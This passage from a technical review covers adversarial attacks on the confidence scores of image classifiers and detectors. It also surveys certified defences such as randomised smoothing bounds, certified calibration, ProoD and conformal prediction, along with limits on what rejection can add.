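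Two further experiments show that the drift term is essential, but aiming the training attack at the evidence apparently isn't. Without the drift term, average accuracy over clean and attacked images fell from 71.5% to 20.1%. Training with an ordinary attack on the label instead of one on the evidence slightly improved average AUGRC, from 6.67 to 6.38.

Training took 363 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 354 for IKL-AT and 545 for TRADES-AWP. Training one network for 200 passes therefore takes about 20 hours. Using the trained network needs no extra passes. The method loses less clean accuracy than the other adversarial methods, but it still loses some. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Stutz and colleagues labelled 91.7% of images correctly despite being much smaller.

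Sournac and colleagues tested with PGD of 20 and 100 steps and with AutoAttack. These attacks target the label, and none is an adaptive attack on the rejection score. Their results suggest that this omission matters. For IKL-AT, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by about four points more on average than 100-step PGD. But PGD did more damage to selective prediction, with an AUGRC of 14.06 under one augmentation, compared with 12.14 for AutoAttack. AutoAttack stops working on an image once its label flips, while PGD continues, which probably leaves the model's wrong answers more confident.

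### What a sound test needs

A test of a confidence gate has to attack the score that the gate reads. If the gate uses entropy, the attacker should optimise entropy, but should also try plain softmax, which did more damage than the direct attack in several of Galil and El-Yaniv's dropout experiments. The tester should fix the threshold on clean data, as the operator would, and report two rates:

- the share of wrong answers below the threshold that an attack can lift above it
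- the share of right answers above the threshold that an attack can push below it

Either rate alone is easy to improve. For example, a detector that sent every altered input to review would score a perfect zero on the first rate and 100% on the second. The table shows what each evaluation of a trained defence covered.

| Study | Attacks the confidence or uncertainty score | Counts damage from raised confidence | Counts damage from lowered confidence | Threshold fixed on clean data |
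|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabinski and colleagues | no | only as a by-product of label attacks | only as a by-product | no |
| Stutz and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ledda and colleagues (2024) | yes | yes, as entropy and calibration | yes, as entropy and calibration | only for unfamiliar images |
| Sournac and colleagues | no | only as a by-product of label attacks | only as a by-product | no |

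The attacks also have to work. Ledda and colleagues measured a span of only 0.15 for their 15th CIFAR-10 network, by far the narrowest, but marked the result as unreliable because the network's design is known to hide useful gradients from an attacker. For a network like that, the tester should add attacks that don't use its gradients, such as random search or changes computed on another model. The tester should use the worst result over all attacks and restarts as the result for each input. Damage that shrinks as the budget grows is a sign of a failed search, as it was for PostNet on the electric-motor data.

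## Mathematical guarantees on confidence under attack

A certified bound is a proof that no change within the perturbation budget can move a score past a stated limit, whatever method the attacker uses. Testing a defence can show only that the attacks tried so far have failed.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing can provide such proofs even for large image classifiers. The operator makes many copies of an input and adds random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the network labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the final answer. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but the new distribution overlaps heavily with the old one, which limits how much the label counts can change.

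Let p be a lower limit on the winner's share of the votes. Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The attacker cannot change the winner with any change of total size (the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes) below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With noise level σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.58. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) sets out the usual procedure. The system uses a small batch of noisy copies of the input to pick the likely top class, and a much larger batch to set p, the lower limit on that class's probability. If p is not above one half, the system abstains.

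Votes discard the network's confidence, since a copy with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the softmax scores over the copies instead. If a label's average score is s, then after any change of total size up to R, its new average s′ must satisfy

Φ( Φ⁻¹(s) − R/σ ) ≤ s′ ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(s) + R/σ )

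The table works this out for σ = 0.25 and R = 0.25, ignoring sampling error.

| Average score before | Lowest possible after | Highest possible after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.996 |
| 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.936 |
| 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.895 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Suppose a gate accepts labels with scores of 0.9 or above. If the detector mislabels a malicious file "benign" with a score of 0.60, an attacker can raise that score to at most 0.895, so the file provably stays in review. A file that starts at 0.70 has no such guarantee. If the detector correctly labels a file malicious and gives "benign" a score of 0.10, the attacker can raise the "benign" score to at most 0.39.

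The lower bound guarantees that a right answer keeps a minimum confidence, which limits underconfidence attacks but does not stop overconfidence attacks. Stopping those requires an upper bound on the score of the wrong label. Kumar and colleagues prove both bounds but test only the lower one.

Using the full distribution of scores gives tighter bounds. The simple bounds assume the worst possible network, which gives a score of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Suppose instead that half the noisy copies of the file with an average score of 0.60 score 0.5 for "benign" and the other half score 0.7. The attacker can raise the share of high-scoring copies from 50% to at most 84%, so the average cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.67. Allowing for sampling error with 100,000 copies raises the limit to about 0.69, still far below the simple bound of 0.895.

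A deployed gate has only the received input, which an attacker may already have altered. The distance between the original and the altered version is the same in both directions, so the bounds also apply from the received input back to the original. If a label scores at least 0.989 on the received version, it must have scored at least 0.9 on the original. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.989 therefore rejects every input that would have failed a 0.9 gate before the attack. Mistakes that already scored above 0.9 can still pass, and Kumar and colleagues caution that their method does not calibrate the scores.

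A total change of 0.25 is also very small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image, it is about 1.2/255 per value. On an ImageNet picture, it is less than a fifth of one brightness level per value. ACE's largest white-box budget on ImageNet, 0.005 per value, allows a total change of 1.9. For the bounds in the table to hold for a change of that size, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.9, almost twice the distance from black to white.

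### Certified calibration

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) ask how much an attacker could damage calibration over a whole set of predictions. They need two guarantees for each prediction, both of which smoothing provides: the label cannot change within radius R, and the confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

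They first bound the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The worst case puts every right answer at its lower limit and every wrong answer at its upper limit:

worst Brier score = (1/N) · [ Σ over right answers of (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong answers of u² ]

If a detector gives one right answer with confidence 0.95 and one wrong answer with confidence 0.60, its Brier score is 0.18 before an attack. Under the limits in the earlier table, the score is at most 0.43 after the attack.

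The worst ECE is harder to find because errors in the same confidence bin can cancel out. Suppose one right and one wrong answer can each have a confidence anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, and both fall in the same bin. The Brier score is worst when the right answer is at 0.85 and the wrong one is at 0.95. Average confidence is then 0.90 and accuracy is 0.50, so the ECE is 0.40. If the attacker raises the right answer's confidence to 0.95, the ECE rises to 0.45.

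Emde and colleagues therefore search over both the bin each prediction falls in and its exact confidence within that bin. This is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem that combines yes-or-no choices with continuous values. Their solver alternates between easier subproblems and finishes within minutes. It found errors up to about 0.2 higher than gradient ascent did on a smoothed version of the ECE. But it is not guaranteed to find the maximum, so the true worst case may be higher than its result, the approximate certified calibration error (ACCE).

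The Brier bound also gives an upper limit on the ECE, because the ECE can never exceed the square root of the Brier score. Cancellation within bins can only make the ECE smaller than the average gap between confidence and correctness, which is never larger than the square root of the average squared gap.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results multiplied by 100. Calibration training fine-tunes an adversarially trained network on inputs altered to worsen its Brier score or ECE. The table shows the better of the two versions.

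| Radius | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 83–86 | 74–78 | 56–59 | 35–38 |
| ACCE, adversarial training | 10.9 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
| ACCE, calibration training | 10.0 | 27.1 | 41.3 | 47.1 |
| Worst Brier score, adversarial training | 8.7 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Worst Brier score, calibration training | 8.1 | 10.2 | 19.4 | 24.9 |

At a radius of 1.00, a Brier bound of 0.249 means ECE is at most 0.50. The ECE of 0.47 found by search is close to that limit, if both figures come from the same network. Calibration training helps mainly at larger radii, and on ImageNet it improved results by only 1–2%. The calibration figures cover only predictions for which smoothing can certify the label, and an attacker may be able to change the labels of the rest.

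Even a small certified ECE would not protect a gate. Emde and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet network at a budget of 2/255, raising its confidence in every predicted label, and its calibration error fell from 9.0% to 0.9%. The limits on individual scores are more useful. On a labelled test set, let W be the number of inputs on which some wrong label can reach the threshold, and C the number on which the right label always stays above it. Then

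worst selective risk = W / (W + C)

If W is 30 and C is 500, an attacker can push the error rate among accepted inputs to at most 5.7%. Guaranteeing this limit requires an upper bound for every wrong label, including labels the network does not currently predict.

### Upper bounds for unfamiliar inputs

Since every label is wrong for an unfamiliar input, a defence needs only an upper bound on the highest score. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* trains networks to keep this bound low, using interval bound propagation. This method computes the lowest and highest possible values of each unit instead of a single value. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.2 and 0.4. Its output lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives an upper bound on how far any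 class's score can exceed the others, and therefore on the confidence.

The training method, GOOD, lowers the guaranteed upper limit on confidence under attack on a large collection of web images. Even if an attacker changes each pixel of a chimpanzee photograph by up to 0.01, one of its CIFAR-10 networks gives no class more than 22.7% confidence, compared with 10% for complete uncertainty.

The guarantees are strong when familiar and unfamiliar images differ clearly. A network that classifies house numbers was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary one, and had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.973 against CIFAR-100 images. The guaranteed AUROC is the score when the network's confidence reaches its upper bound on every unfamiliar image.

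The guarantees are much weaker when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images look alike. The recommended GOOD network for CIFAR-10 is trained with the worst-case penalty on only the easiest 80% of the web images in each batch, because some of the others show CIFAR-10 classes. It was 90.1% accurate, but its guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-100 was only 0.423, which is worse than chance. Outlier exposure had a lower AUROC of 0.110 under an actual attack. Without an attack, it scored 0.924, compared with 0.856 for GOOD. Applying the penalty to all the web images raised GOOD's guaranteed AUROC to 0.542 but lowered its AUROC without an attack to 0.700.

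Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, note that GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks and does not scale to ImageNet. Their own system, ProoD, adds a small certified network that estimates the probability π(x) that an input is familiar. It mixes the classifier's output q with an even spread over the K classes:

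final probability of class k = π(x) · qₖ(x) + (1 − π(x)) / K

Since qₖ is at most 1, the confidence cannot exceed 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · π(x), even if the attacker controls the classifier completely. With ten classes and a certified limit of 0.2 on π, the highest possible confidence is 0.28. Keeping the confidence below a threshold of 0.9 only requires π to stay below 0.889.

The mixing never changes which class ranks first, so it does not affect accuracy, but it can lower confidence on familiar inputs. If π is 0.7 for a familiar image, its confidence cannot exceed 0.73 with ten classes, and a gate at 0.9 sends it to review. The operator can raise all the π values to avoid this, but doing so weakens the guarantees. Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss in accuracy or in ordinary OOD detection. Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of ReLU networks grows far from the training data,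 and ProoD avoids this problem too.

Neither method limits confidence in wrong labels for familiar inputs. A low confidence bound on test images also doesn't guarantee a low bound on a new kind of image. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) points out that methods of this type depend heavily on the quality of the unfamiliar images used in training.

### Prediction sets that keep the right label

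Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of one label with a score. The operator runs the model on labelled calibration examples and finds a threshold τ that the right label's score reaches in, for example, 90% of them. For a new input, the set contains every label that scores at least τ. If new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time. This share is also called coverage, but it differs from a gate's coverage.

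Suppose the threshold τ is 0.30 and a photograph of a dog scores 0.55 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox". The prediction set is {cat, dog}, and a gate that accepts only single labels sends the photograph to review. If an attacker lowers "dog" to 0.25 and raises "cat" to 0.65, the set shrinks to {cat} and the gate accepts the wrong label. The 90% guarantee no longer holds because the altered photograph does not come from the same source as the calibration examples.

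Combining prediction sets with certified models can repair this, as in 2022 work by Gendler, Weng and colleagues that Emde and colleagues cite. For example, under the bounds on averaged scores, if the right label originally scored at least 0.30, a change with R/σ = 1 cannot push it below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.30) − 1) = 0.064. Lowering the threshold to 0.064, with a small further allowance for sampling error, therefore restores the guarantee. But the set for the dog photograph now contains all three labels, with or without an attack. A single-label set requires every other label to score below 0.064, so many more sound inputs go to review.

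Even a restored coverage guarantee does not mean that accepted answers are usually right. Suppose coverage is 90% on 1,000 inputs, and the 700 that get a single label are accepted. All 100 misses could be among those 700, which would be an error rate of 14%. A model that always outputs every label has perfect coverage but cannot rank its answers.

Average coverage is especially weak protection when attacks are rare. If 1% of files are malicious, a detector can omit "malicious" from the prediction set for all of them and still have 99% coverage. The operator can avoid this by calibrating on malicious files alone and accepting a file as benign only if its set doesn't include "malicious". With the lowered threshold and a 90% target, at most 10% of malicious files should pass, as long as the files, before the attacker alters them, resemble those in the calibration set.

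### What rejection can add

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much a detector can gain by rejecting inputs. He calls a detector robust at distance ε on an input if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. From any such detector, he builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

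1. Run the detector on the received input. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for a version that the detector accepts, and output that version's label.

The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original, which lies within ε/2 of the received input. Any input the search finds lies at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

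The search that turns a detector into a classifier is far too slow for practical use, so the proof does not rule out good detectors, but it does make some claims about them hard to believe. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% at 4/255. Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to achieve this much robustness with more computing, because current methods seem to be limited by data.

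He checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best then available. On CIFAR-10, the claims for Feinman and colleagues' detector implied a classifier with at least 43% robust accuracy at a distance where the best classifier had 36%. Most of the 14 papers had not tested adaptive attacks. Certified defences, whose results are proven, fit the theory closely. The best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. These comparisons date from 2022, but the proof does not depend on them.

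A confidence gate that rejects low-confidence inputs can roughly double the size of input change a system withstands at a given error rate. A vendor who claims much more should be able to explain why the same system does not also imply a breakthrough in classification. However, Tramèr counts an input as a failure if the detector mislabels or rejects the original, before any attack. His result therefore does not limit how many low-confidence wrong answers an attacker can push above the gate's threshold. It also does not cover printed patches, because the proof adds two distances, and that step fails under the usual measure of patch size.

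### Abstaining when an attacker adds inputs

Some attackers can add inputs to a stream from which the system keeps learning. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a learner that predicts or abstains on each of T inputs and then sees the correct label. Most inputs come from a fixed source, but an attacker can insert others without revealing which they are. The learner's error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of abstentions on genuine inputs, so abstaining on an inserted input does not add to it.

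When the learner knows the source distribution, earlier work limits the error to a multiple of log T, where T is the number of inputs. Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge, the error must grow at least as fast as √T for some very simple sets of rules. For a million inputs, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000, although the unknown constants also matter.

In the proof, the attacker divides the stream into about √T blocks of √T inputs and makes only one random block genuine. The learner cannot tell which one, so each abstention has about a 1/√T chance of falling on a genuine input. The labels are arranged so that each prediction has a similar chance of being wrong. Over T inputs, the learner makes about √T errors whether it predicts or abstains.

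One method for linear detectors with two features has an error that grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of inputs, or about 10,000 for a million inputs. The learner predicts only when a mistake would reveal a guaranteed amount of information about the true rule, and otherwise abstains. Earlier work showed that attackers can defeat such detectors by adding correctly labelled examples if the detectors cannot abstain.

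The model does not suit most confidence gates, because operators rarely learn the right label for an input they have accepted. It also does not penalize abstaining on inserted inputs, so it leaves out the harm from a flooding attack.

### What a gate can use today

For images, the most direct option is to smooth the network and raise the threshold, as in the change from 0.9 to 0.989. The main drawback is the amount of computation. Kumar and colleagues allow at most a 0.1% chance of error per input from sampling. At that level, 100,000 noisy copies of the input give a margin of 0.006, so the measured average must reach 0.995. With fewer than about 27,000 copies, even a perfect average would fail because the margin is too wide.

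Counting votes takes fewer runs than averaging scores. If about 610 noisy copies all vote for the same label, the operator can be 99.9% sure that the label's true share of votes is at least 0.989. The gate then measures agreement between copies instead of the network's confidence, and an input with a few votes for other labels needs more copies. In the earlier example of 100,000 items a day, checking the roughly 97,000 that pass an ordinary gate would take 59 million runs with votes, compared with 9.7 billion with averaged scores. An attacker who can resubmit the same file many times may benefit from a lucky draw of noise, so the operator should limit resubmissions.

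Smoothing also requires a network trained on noisy inputs, and larger radii reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Emde and colleagues' networks were certifiably correct on only 35–38% of images at a radius of 1.00. An operator would probably have to either accept a guarantee that covers only very small changes or review many more inputs.

ProoD takes much less compute to run because it needs one extra network instead of thousands of repeated runs. It makes sense when unfamiliar inputs are the main danger and the operator has a broad collection of them for training. Certified calibration is better suited to periodic audits on labelled data than to decisions about single inputs.

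These guarantees are hard to apply to language models. The Gaussian bounds apply to continuous inputs, such as pixels, and do not cover an attacker who swaps words in a prompt. An operator could add noise to the picture given to a vision-language model, but this would take hundreds or thousands of runs per answer, and a written answer may change from one noisy copy to the next.
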